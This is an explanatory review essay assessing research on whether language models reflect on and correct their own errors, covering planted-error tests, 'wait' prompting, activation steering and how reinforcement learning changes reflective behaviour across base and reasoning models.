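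A pair counts among the 231 or the 154 if it has at least one success, however many items the dataset contains. A model with a 0.1% chance of getting each item right by luck would almost certainly succeed at least once on the 9,070 GSM8K items, but would have only a 4% chance of doing so on the 41 TriviaQA items taken from the 7B models' own errors.

Of the 240 pairs, 154 (about 64.2%) had at least one success. The paper also incorrectly describes this figure as the share of "task attempts" in which the models showed some ability to correct themselves. The share of individual attempts that succeeded could be far lower.

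Some items are easy to get right without examining the reasoning. Seven of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that rejects the supplied answer will give the correct one. In the word problems, omitting the last step can leave every earlier step correct. In the radiator example, only the stated total is wrong, and the model just has to add the cost of the labour. Adding a needless step after the answer leaves the correct answer in the prompt. These two changes account for over a quarter of the word-problem items.

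The examples that Shah and colleagues print include several doubtful cases. A 13B model had to calculate how much water was left in a mixture after someone spilled a litre of orange drink. It first answered 14.67 litres because it subtracted the whole spilled litre as if it were pure water. After "Wait," it rounded up to 15 on the grounds that 14.67 is not a whole number, which gave the correct answer even though the model never found its error. Another model, asked for pi to three decimal places, called the question ambiguous and mentioned 3.14159, 3.142 and 3.141. The scorer marked this correct because it accepts any response that contains the right answer.

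In one counting problem, the planted text ended with a remark about having forgotten the couch but left the total at 9. A 32B model repeated the remark and corrected the total to 10, but the reflection was already in the planted text.

A model can also reflect explicitly but misidentify the mistake. When asked to correct a count of vegetables, the same checkpoint wrote that it had forgotten the onion and raised the total from 10 to 11. The supplied reasoning had included the onion but counted three cabbages as one, so the correct total was 12. The scorer marked the answer wrong, but the paper lists the response as explicit reflection.

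### Correcting, continuing or starting again

A model can also recover by ignoring the supplied reasoning and solving the problem from the beginning. Suppose a checkpoint solves 30% of word problems unaided and a later one solves 60%. If both start again, the recovery rate doubles between the two checkpoints, even though neither has looked for an error. Better arithmetic and reading alone could therefore explain the rise in accuracy with pretraining. Shah and colleagues report no comparison with a fresh attempt at the same questions.

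On GSM8K, the share of items with a correct answer and explicit reflection had a correlation of 0.86 with compute, compared with 0.01 for the share with a correct answer and no explicit reflection. The gains came in answers that pointed out a mistake, which is more than we would expect from a general improvement in arithmetic.

However, implicit reflection can improve even when its figure stays flat, because both figures are shares of all items and growth in explicit reflection leaves fewer answers that could count as implicit successes. Suppose explicit reflection rises from 10% to 60% of answers, while correct answers without it stay at 9% of all items. Accuracy among answers without explicit reflection has then risen from 10% (9 of every 90) to 22.5% (9 of every 40).

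In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) reused the planted GSM8K errors and tried other words in place of "Wait". They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, and Gemma3-4B, a post-trained model from Google.

| Text added after the flawed reasoning | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Alternatively" | 47.0% | 68.4% |
| "Wait" | 36.0% | 58.7% |
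| "Check" | 36.3% | 53.7% |
| A marker for the end of a text | 32.8% | 25.2% |
| "#" | 28.1% | 32.7% |
| "Answer" | 3.7% | 15.7% |

For the base model, "Wait" was only about three points better than the end marker, which expresses no doubt. "Answer" was far worse because it pushed the model to give a result without any working. On a held-out part of the data, "Then" reached 46% and "Additionally" 44%, though neither word suggests an error, while "Verify" reached 38%. For this model, being able to continue calculating seems to have mattered more than being prompted to doubt.

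The results are less clear for Gemma. "Wait" more than doubled its accuracy compared with the end marker, and on the held-out data "Oops" scored 70%, the highest of the words Chang and colleagues list. But "Furthermore" reached 59%, ahead of "Verify" at 53%.

The scoring makes all these comparisons somewhat uncertain. A response counted as correct if any number in it matched the right answer, which favours long responses with many numbers over a single direct answer.

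A more direct test is to ask the model where the error is. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) planted one error in each arithmetic chain or equation solution, then asked a 4B Qwen3 model to identify the earliest incorrect step. The model identified the exact step in a meaningful share of cases and sometimes chose a later one. A model cannot pass this test just by solving the problem again. But the Qwen3 model had been trained to follow instructions, so the result does not establish what the half-trained OLMo-2 models were doing.

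### Trading pretraining compute for test-time compute

Shah and colleagues also asked whether a less trained model could match a more trained one by writing more. They estimated test-time compute as 2nw, where n is the number of weights and w is the number of words generated. For the 32B checkpoints on GSM8K-Platinum, they set several targets for the number of flawed problems to solve and added up to two "Wait," triggers so that weaker checkpoints could reach them. Checkpoints with more pretraining needed less test-time compute to reach the same target. The researchers excluded one checkpoint from this analysis as an outlier.

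They take this as further evidence that pretraining improves reflection. The same thing would happen if pretraining simply made the model better at word problems, because a better solver needs fewer extra attempts.

By the researchers' formulas, training a 32B model on 3 trillion more tokens takes about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, while generating 100 words takes 6.4 × 10¹². If the extra training saved 100 words per problem, the model would have to solve about 90 billion problems before the savings matched the compute used in training. A developer would need other reasons to do the extra training, such as better performance on other tasks.

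### Planted errors and errors that models make themselves

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether it matters who appears to have made an error. Unlike base models, chat models receive text marked as coming from the user or from the model itself, so Tsui could put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. He tested 14 open models that had been post-trained but were not reasoning models.

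The "blind spot" compares how often a model corrects errors that appear to be its own with how often it corrects the same errors in the user's message. It is one minus the ratio of the first accuracy to the second. If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message and 28.4% of the same errors in its own answer, its blind spot is 64.5%. The average across the 14 models was also 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the model's apparent error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which means many of the models could correct the error but did not by default.

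Tsui attributes this to post-training on polished answers. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the median example contained none of the words that usually signal a correction. In OpenThoughts3, a dataset written by a reasoning model, the median example contained 170. When he trained a small Llama chat model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Post-training may therefore suppress self-correction as well as encourage it, in which case a chat model's behavior would be weak evidence of what its base model can do. But Tsui did not test any models that had only been pretrained.

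He also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When he presented these as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These rates are low partly because he chose errors that each model had already missed once. Even so, a high recovery rate on planted errors is a poor estimate of how often a model would correct its own.

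## Drawing out reflection with another model's reasoning, and by changing internal activations

Shah and colleagues gave base models the word "Wait," and recorded what came next. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues instead gave a base model another model's reasoning up to the point where that model wrote "wait", then tested whether the base model would reflect without being given the word. They call this method reflection-inducing probing.

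### Borrowed reasoning

The base model was Qwen2.5-1.5B. The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained to imitate R1. After this reasoning model answered a MATH-500 problem, the researchers cut its answer just before a reflection word. They then put the problem and the truncated answer into the base model's prompt and had the base model continue.

In one problem, the reasoning model has to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It substitutes the numbers into the formula for the angle, gets 3/0, and writes, "Wait, division by zero?" If the text were cut just before "Wait", the base model would be given the working up to 3/0 and no sign that anything was wrong.

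The base model reflected in 0.6% of cases when answering on its own and in 18.6% when given another model's reasoning. The reasoning model reflected in almost 100%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the ability to reflect develops during pretraining but rarely shows.

Their printed example of unprompted reflection is weak. Asked to find the first term of a sequence, the base model writes a numbered outline whose eighth step begins with "Reconsider". That word is on the researchers' keyword list, so the response counts as reflective. The model's final answer is 2, but the correct answer is 504.

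The 18.6% and the almost 100% also measure different things. The reasoning model's answers averaged about 4,755 tokens, and an answer counted if it contained even one keyword. The base model started from a single point, chosen because the reasoning model had written "wait" there once. The reasoning model might have continued differently from that point in a second sample. A fairer comparison would use how often it writes "wait" there across repeated samples, which the researchers do not report.

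The base model may simply have imitated the reasoning model's style. The borrowed reasoning is informal and in the first person ("Okay, so I need to convert the…"), and such text probably contains "wait" more often than a textbook solution does. To test this, the researchers could have cut the borrowed reasoning at points where the reasoning model carried on without any doubt, but they report no such control. If the base model wrote "wait" just as often at those points, the style would explain the result. If it did so less often, something in the reasoning itself must have prompted the word.

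Imitation can still be useful, since a model that copies a habit of doubt may find a real error. The researchers could not show this because they only counted keywords and did not judge what the base model wrote after them.

### The wrong base model

Zhu and colleagues describe their reasoning model as a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* listing and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) both give its base as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The same problem affects the larger model in Zhu and colleagues' study, a distilled 7B model whose base NVIDIA gives as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The Math models are a separate series, which Qwen does not recommend for tasks other than mathematics.

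The study therefore does not compare one model before and after training, and the extra mathematical pretraining may explain part of the difference between 0.6% and almost 100%. The true base model may also reflect more often than the one tested, since Liu and colleagues found reflective phrases in the output of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before any reinforcement learning. This does not affect the rise from 0.6% to 18.6%, because both figures come from the same base model.

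### A direction for reflection

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called its activation or hidden state, which has 1,536 numbers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This list also carries information about the earlier text, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's list.

Zhu and colleagues collected the activations at the token just before "wait", which was often a full stop or a closing bracket. For comparison, they took the same kinds of token from places where no reflection followed within 100 tokens, so that they were not just comparing full stops with ordinary words. The base model rarely reflected, so they used another model's reasoning to get enough examples from it.

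They then plotted the activations in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that places similar points close together. In both models the two groups overlapped in the early layers and separated clearly in the later ones. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the base model already has the capability.

But we should expect some separation. If a model gives "wait" a high probability after one full stop and a low probability after another, the activations at those full stops must differ. Full stops before "Therefore" would probably form a group too, and that wouldn't be evidence of skill in logic. The plots suggest that the base model distinguishes the contexts in which "wait" is likely, but they can't show whether it would find an error.

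The researchers also used these activations to change the model's behaviour, a technique called activation steering. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation of the non-reflective group from that of the reflective group. The difference, v, is their self-reflection direction. *ReflCtrl* (2025), a later method, computes the same kind of difference at the first token of a reflective step instead of the token before it.

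While the model was writing, they replaced each activation h at the chosen layers with

h + α ⟨h, v⟩ v

where α sets the strength and ⟨h, v⟩ is the dot product, which is positive if h points along v and negative if it points the other way. Suppose activations had only two numbers, v were (2, 0) and α were 0.1. An activation of (3, 1) would become (4.2, 1), and (−3, 1) would become (−4.2, 1). A positive α therefore does not push every activation towards reflection. It amplifies whatever the activation already has along v, in either direction, and a small negative α shrinks it.

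### What the steering changed

These are the results on MATH-500 with a positive α:

| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered | Average tokens, unsteered | Average tokens, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5% | 36.9% | 1,515 | 1,836 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8% | 56.8% | 1,294 | 2,671 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 44.0% | 57.7% | 1,613 | 2,887 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84.1% | 87.4% | 4,755 | 9,458 |
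| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.7% | 93.5% | 3,585 | 8,959 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 12%" refers to Qwen2.5-7B, which improved by 12 points on this benchmark. Llama improved more, but it had already been through post-training. With steering, Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly from 16.2% to 14.8%.

The other headline figure, a 32% cut in length, applies only to the distilled 7B model on MATH-500. With a negative α, its answers shrank from 3,585 to 2,439 tokens and its accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.2%. In the other tests, the distilled models' answers shrank by 11% to 27%. The researchers report no such results for base models.

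Some evidence suggests the direction represents more than the word "wait". When the researchers forced Qwen2.5-7B to continue by adding "wait" to short answers, its answers became three times as long but its accuracy rose only to 46.0%. Directions computed from GPQA Diamond also improved the distilled models on MATH-500. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) reports a similar steering experiment on a distilled 7B model, in which using "Hmm" in place of "Wait" gave closely matching results. That is reassuring about reasoning models, but a base model may reflect in other words, as the "Reconsider" example suggests.

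Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy and length for the steered answers, not how often the models reflected, and they did not compare their direction with a random one of the same size. Steering may have helped the base models in other ways, such as making them write out more working or finish with an answer the scorer could read. Without steering, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 5.7% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so the scorer probably couldn't read many of its answers. The researchers also chose α using 10% of each benchmark, which is three problems for AIME 2024.

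### A direction that the base model does not act on

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, did measure the behaviour itself. They had GPT-4o mark the sentences in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, ran Llama-3.1-8B over the same text, and recorded its activations shortly before those sentences. They used these activations to compute a direction by difference of means, then added it to the activations of both the Llama base model and the distilled reasoning model built on it.

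The reasoning model began to backtrack, writing words such as "Wait" and "But", but the base model never did. A direction computed from the reasoning model's own activations was nearly the same and had the same effects. The direction did not directly raise the probability of "Wait", so it seems to represent something that comes before the decision to backtrack. Tests of whether this was uncertainty were inconclusive.

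A base model can therefore represent something related to backtracking without being able to use it to backtrack. This is direct evidence, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, that separable activations don't show that a model has a skill. Llama-3.1-8B was also the only model in Liu and colleagues' pilot study that produced no reflective phrases, so the Qwen models might respond differently.

### Steering a base model step by step

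Venhoff and colleagues used several directions and switched between them as the base model worked through a problem. They hypothesized that base models can already carry out the steps of good reasoning and that training mainly teaches them when to use each one.

They first sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into categories, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation with a few features. They limited it to 5 to 50 features in total so that each feature represented a category of sentence. A language model then named the categories, with names such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins". For each category, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model had.

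During the test, the base model generates the answer while the reasoning model processes it. At each token, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to select a category, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. In the first version of the study, from October 2025, the program also tried several steering strengths and kept the token with the highest probability under the reasoning model.

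The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model was closed by steering. Their best result was with Qwen2.5-32B, steered by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 63.4% to 84.4%, compared with 86.4% for QwQ-32B itself. Steering 12% of the tokens therefore closed 91% of the gap. For Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, steering closed only 1.8 points of a 52-point gap, or 3.5%.

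In a later version, Venhoff and colleagues changed the method and tested nine pairs of models. Steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the four pairs whose reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for the other five. Four of those five reasoning models were distilled from R1, and the fifth was QwQ-32B, which had produced the earlier 91% result. The researchers now describe QwQ-32B's training as a mixture of example answers and reinforcement learning.

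The difference makes sense if reinforcement learning mostly reinforces what a base model already samples, while distillation trains it on answers from a much larger model. The difference also limits what we can learn about reinforcement learning from Zhu and colleagues' comparison, because their reasoning models were distilled.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) offers a somewhat different account, in which training reorganises the whole course of the reasoning. It models a chain of thought as a series of switches between internal states, and finds that reasoning models have more distinct patterns of switching than their base models. The individual steps could still have been present before training, and transferring the reasoning models' dynamics to base models improved the base models' results on hard problems.

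### How much the reasoning model contributes

In the first version of their study, Venhoff and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed to the results for Qwen2.5-32B on MATH-500. One part was a general vector, trained on whole answers from the reasoning model to capture habits such as writing in the first person.

| Steering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
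| General vector and random directions | 77.2% |
| General vector and category vectors, with categories chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Full method | 84.4% |

The general vector alone accounts for 13.4 of the 21 points gained. Choosing the right category at the right moment adds 6.6 points over choosing at random, which is a real gain but much smaller than you would expect from the paper's title. The same unsteered base model scored 59.4% in another of the paper's comparisons, so differences of a few points may be noise.

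Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors contain too little information to supply the answers to hundreds of problems. This is a good argument about the vectors, but the reasoning model also repeatedly selects among them, and each choice among 15 categories can carry up to 3.9 bits of information. If an answer has 500 tokens and steering affects 12% of them, the 60 choices can carry up to 234 bits, while a whole number from 0 to 999 needs only 10 bits. The small number of vectors therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that the reasoning model passes on solutions, though this calculation doesn't show that it does.

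The vectors are also a product of training. Adding a fixed vector at a layer has the same effect as changing a bias, one of a model's ordinary learned parameters. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* trained such vectors in four base models and matched or exceeded the accuracy of full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH. Fifteen vectors for a model the size of Qwen2.5-1.5B hold about 23,000 numbers, too few to store much new mathematics, so most of the skill was probably already in the base model. But a tester with only the base model could not use Venhoff and colleagues' method to bring it out, because that method needs a reasoning model to learn from.

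Their results also concern reasoning in general more than reflection. In the four pairs with reinforcement learning, the most frequently steered categories were calculation, planning, listing the given data and stating the answer. Categories that suggest self-monitoring, such as "Metacognitive Markers", ranked high only in pairs where steering recovered little. In the smallest of the four pairs, "Answer Declarations" accounted for about 30% of the steered tokens, so part of that pair's gain may have come from stating answers more clearly.

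One printed answer does contain a check. The steered Qwen2.5-32B is asked for the largest possible value of an expression and first gets 1. It then writes that this "seems to be an underestimation" and tries other values until it reaches the correct answer, 17. Without steering, the model gets the problem wrong. None of the six categories steered in this answer is about checking, and most of the steering was for calculation and for breaking the problem into parts. The check may therefore have come from the base model, once steering had led it into a longer solution.

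## Where the behaviours come from: base models compared and training data traced

Some base models check their work much more often than others, and this affects how much they gain from reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, by training both on Countdown, a game in which players combine a few given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

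Each model trained for 250 steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a small bonus for the right format. Both started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write much longer answers and its accuracy improved. It finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

### Four behaviours in two base models

Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four behaviours, illustrated here with the same Countdown problem:

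| Behaviour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result against what the problem requires | "30 + 3 = 33, which is not 32." |
| Backtracking | Openly giving up an approach that has failed | "Adding all four numbers gives 62, so I'll try multiplying." |
| Subgoal setting | Dividing the problem into smaller steps | "First I'll make 8 from 25, 30 and 3." |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the target | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need an 8." |

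GPT-4o-mini counted these behaviours in the models' answers. Before training, Qwen showed all four substantially more often than Llama-3.2-3B. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model over twenty times its size, so size alone does not explain the difference. The larger Llama generally showed them more often than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked.

Qwen's accuracy rose as verification and backtracking became more frequent, while Llama rarely showed either behaviour during training. Later in training, Qwen often stopped commenting on its results and tried one combination after another until it found one that worked. It was presumably still comparing each result with the target, but a search for phrases such as "too high" would show a decline in verification.

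### Teaching Llama to backtrack

To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama to show them before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of them. They made five such datasets, all with backtracking, alone or with other behaviours.

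After the same reinforcement learning, the primed Llama models matched or exceeded Qwen. In the model primed with all four behaviours, training strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened the other two.

Two control datasets tested whether longer output alone would improve Llama's results. One had empty chains of thought, and the other had chains of placeholder tokens as long as the real solutions. With either dataset, Llama finished at about 30% to 35%, roughly the same as without priming. Qwen did worse after training on empty chains because it stopped using the behaviours it had shown before.

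Llama also improved just as much when every priming example ended in a wrong answer. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours matter more than correct solutions. But a Countdown search that ends in a wrong answer can consist of accurate calculations and sensible decisions to abandon each attempt, so these examples could still teach Llama how to search.

The experiment is good evidence that backtracking helps a model learn Countdown, a game that rewards trying many combinations. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' broader suggestion that a model may need such behaviours from the start. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, saw verification and backtracking go from nearly absent to common in Mistral-Small-24B during zero-RL.

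Gandhi and colleagues also tried to supply the behaviours through pretraining text. Backtracking and verification were rare in the 200,000 documents they examined from two collections of mathematical text. They therefore selected some documents that contained the behaviours and others that had almost none, and had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite both sets as questions with first-person reasoning and answers. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. Llama reached about Qwen's level after training on the first set and then on Countdown, but improved little with the second set.

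This shows that far less text than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining can change what reinforcement learning achieves. It does not show that ordinary web text would have the same effect. The researchers told Qwen2.5-32B to include the target behaviours in its rewritten reasoning for the first set, and left that instruction out for the second. Llama therefore learned partly from reasoning written by a Qwen model.

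If training mainly strengthens existing behaviours, it might work even with a poor reward. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues, studied rewards that do not track whether an answer is correct. *Inherited, Not Invented*, by Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), cites it as evidence that training with such rewards still amplifies a base model's behaviours, and that the gains of Qwen models depend on behaviours present before training. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from something the model could already do. A model without useful behaviours to strengthen would gain less, so it is risky to generalise from Qwen to other model families.

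### Counting "wait" in 120 models

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) mentions a hypothesis that Qwen models respond well to reinforcement learning because they often use words such as "wait" and "verify". Measurements of the Qwen2.5 base models contradict this for "wait". When Kou and colleagues sampled answers to MATH-500 problems from Qwen2.5-32B, the word did not occur in 424,454 tokens.

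Researchers counted "wait" in the output of 120 models to find out at which stage of training the word appears. They included every spelling and divided the count by the length of the text so that longer answers did not inflate the result. If a model wrote the word less than once per 20,000 tokens, they treated it as absent.

Eighteen of the models were trained with zero-RL from base models that did not use the word. Its use stayed below the threshold in 17 of them, although accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Another 14 models, which also started without the word, were fine-tuned on worked reasoning, and 13 of them began using it. The exception, a model from NVIDIA, opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

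Three models built on Qwen2.5-32B show the difference:

| Model | Training after Qwen2.5-32B | MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 91.4% | less than 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Example answers from R1 | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Example answers, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

The three score about the same, so a model does not need to write "wait" to do well on these problems.

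The prompt accounts for part of the gain, as in Liu and colleagues' tests of templates. Kou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the prompts of three training projects. It scored 16.9%, 35.8% and 43.0% before training, while the trained models all scored between 75% and 80%. The apparent gain therefore ranged from 33 to 59 points, even though the base model was the same. The differences in starting score don't affect the word counts after training, which were close to zero for all three trained models.

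### How a model can reflect without writing "wait"

These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier studies that found reflection in Qwen2.5 base models, because those studies looked for other evidence. Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their later keyword list, and Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label behaviours regardless of wording. Kou and colleagues measured the use of "wait", and they acknowledge that a model can reflect without it.

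The two measures gave very different results for Mistral-Small-24B. Zeng and colleagues saw checking become common in this model, but Kou and colleagues found only seven matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from the released version. The few genuine uses were all "But wait!", written after the final answer. The two groups used different problems, and GPT-4o may have labelled some answers wrongly, but both results would be compatible with a real increase in checking.

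Kou and colleagues also considered whether zero-RL might have introduced a different word with the same function as "wait". They trained Qwen2.5-Math models themselves and searched for sentences that began with any of a list of openings. "Hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" were practically absent, and nearly all the matches were "however". The models are therefore unlikely to have replaced "wait" with another interjection, but they may still have checked results silently.

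A model can write "wait" often without checking its work often. Kou and colleagues compared Olmo-3-7B's answers to the same problem before and after reinforcement learning. The base model used "wait" 10 times in 2,162 tokens, and the trained model used it 36 times in 2,764. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the trained model wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates a value that was already right.

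### When the word entered Olmo-3

Olmo-3 is useful for tracing the word because the Allen Institute for AI published checkpoints from each stage of pretraining. The institute also released a zero-RL version. The rates below come from the 7B model's answers to MATH-500:

| Stage | Accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of general pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
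| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After zero-RL | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The word became about a hundred times more frequent during mid-training, when the training data included chains of thought. Its meaning changed too. In samples of 27 uses from each stage, reviewers judged 2 to be reflective in the first stage and 15 in mid-training.

This result shows at which stage the word appeared but not which examples caused it, because mid-training also changed other parts of the data. The experiment with the rewritten mathematical documents complements this result because Gandhi and colleagues controlled the format and amount of text. Together, the two results make it likely that worked reasoning in the training data can produce both the word and the behaviour.

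Reinforcement learning then increased the use of "wait" in Olmo-3 about two and a half times. It also raised the rate in MiMo-7B, an open model from Xiaomi, from 4.95 to 6.62. But the effect depended on the training setup. When Kou and colleagues trained the Olmo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for moving away from the original model, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value. In the institute's training run, it had risen to 1.58 times that value by the same step.

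The size of the increase also depends on the sampling temperature. The figure of 12.68 is for 1.0. At 0.6, the trained model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its answers reached the length limit. Many of those uses of "wait" probably come from answers that had begun to repeat themselves.

Training can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,", which raised the word's rate from almost zero to 7.52. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word did not occur once in about 3 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A longer token limit gave nearly the same result, so the need to fit answers within the limit does not alone explain the word's disappearance.

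This looks like the opposite of what happened to Llama, where training strengthened the backtracking that priming had introduced. The difference may lie in the examples. Claude's Countdown solutions showed a search method that led to more correct answers. The 512 solutions were short and already correct, and "Wait," only opened sentences. If the word didn't help the model reach an answer, nothing in training would have preserved it. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

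### The exceptions from Qwen3-4B-Base

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B was the only zero-RL model in which the frequency of "wait" rose above the threshold. Its base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to introduce corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here."

A second team found a larger increase from the same base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and no fine-tuning on examples. On AIME problems, "Wait" rose from about 0.3 to 5.7 uses per answer. Part of the increase is due to length, because the average answer grew from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens. Dividing by these averages gives a rough rate per 1,000 tokens, which can be set beside those of Kou and colleagues:

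| Zero-RL from Qwen3-4B-Base | Test problems | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kou and colleagues' own training | MATH-500 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| General-Reasoner | MATH-500 | 0.002 | 0.29 |
| Zhang and colleagues' training | AIME 2022–2025 | about 0.09 | about 0.88 |

The three runs used the same base model, but their starting rates differ because they used different problems, prompts and sampling settings. On Zhang and colleagues' harder problems, the base model's rate was already above the 0.05 threshold, so their run is not quite a second case of training from a base model without the word.

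Even a rate below the threshold can give reinforcement learning something to strengthen. At 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would contain about 200 uses of "wait". The count of zero for Qwen2.5-32B also does not show that the model never writes the word.

Kou and colleagues suspect that the word "wait" was latent in Qwen3-4B-Base. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes a stage of pretraining with more reasoning and synthetic data, but does not make clear whether that data included chains of thought. Another hint is that Zhang and colleagues' trained model usually began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem", a conversational opening in the same style as "wait". Training may have made that whole style more common, including "wait".

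Zero-RL usually leaves "wait" as rare as it was, but it can make the word common in a model that has some tendency to use it. The effect depends on the training method as well as the base model, since Kou and colleagues' own run from Qwen3-4B-Base barely changed the rate.

### Whether "wait" follows an error

A word that expresses doubt is most useful if it appears after mistakes and seldom after correct steps. The tests on the half-trained OLMo-2 models could not measure this, because all the reasoning in them contained errors. For each problem, Kou and colleagues took a series of correct steps and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue from both versions and recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences.

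This gives two rates. The hit rate, H, is how often the marker follows an error, and the false-alarm rate, F, is how often it follows correct steps. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, combines them into two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is higher when the model's use of the marker distinguishes errors from correct steps more clearly. The criterion, c, is lower when the model writes the marker more readily, whether or not there is an error.

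Suppose one model writes "wait" after 84% of errors and 16% of correct steps. Its d′ is about 2 and its c is 0. A second model writes "wait" after 84% of errors and 84% of correct steps, so its d′ is 0 and its c is about −1. The second model flags just as many errors, but its "wait" gives no information about whether a step is wrong.

For the word "wait" alone, Olmo-3-7B gave these results:

| Model | After an error | After correct steps | d′ | c |
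|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The base model was already more than twice as likely to write "wait" after an error, which is better evidence of error detection than a keyword count. It had not yet had any post-training, though it had seen chains of thought in mid-training. Reinforcement learning made its use of the word more sensitive to errors, but also made the word more common after correct steps. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more frequent, and they report that they were wrong.

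Reinforcement learning had less effect on models that had already been fine-tuned on reasoning. In the 7B Think version of Olmo-3, the d′ for all revision markers rose from 0.82 to 1.02, while during zero-RL it rose from 0.57 to 1.09. In the 32B Think version it fell from 0.97 to 0.86, which could be due to chance.

Even a sensitive marker of errors can be a poor guide when errors are rare. If one step in twenty contained an error and the rates in the table applied to every step, only about 11% of the base model's uses of "wait" and about 13% of the trained model's would follow an error.

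The test covers only arithmetic errors that the researchers planted, and it does not require the model to fix them. A model can write "wait", look at the wrong step and carry on with the same mistake.

### A judge that reversed the trend

Kou and colleagues also wanted to know how often the models revised their reasoning, whichever words they used. They had two language models judge this, and compared the results with the agreed labels of ten people with PhD-level training. The comparison covered 60 sentences from Olmo-3-7B before and late in zero-RL. The shares below are weighted, because the researchers had deliberately picked more sentences of some kinds than of others:

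| Who judged | Sentences that revise, base model | Sentences that revise, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

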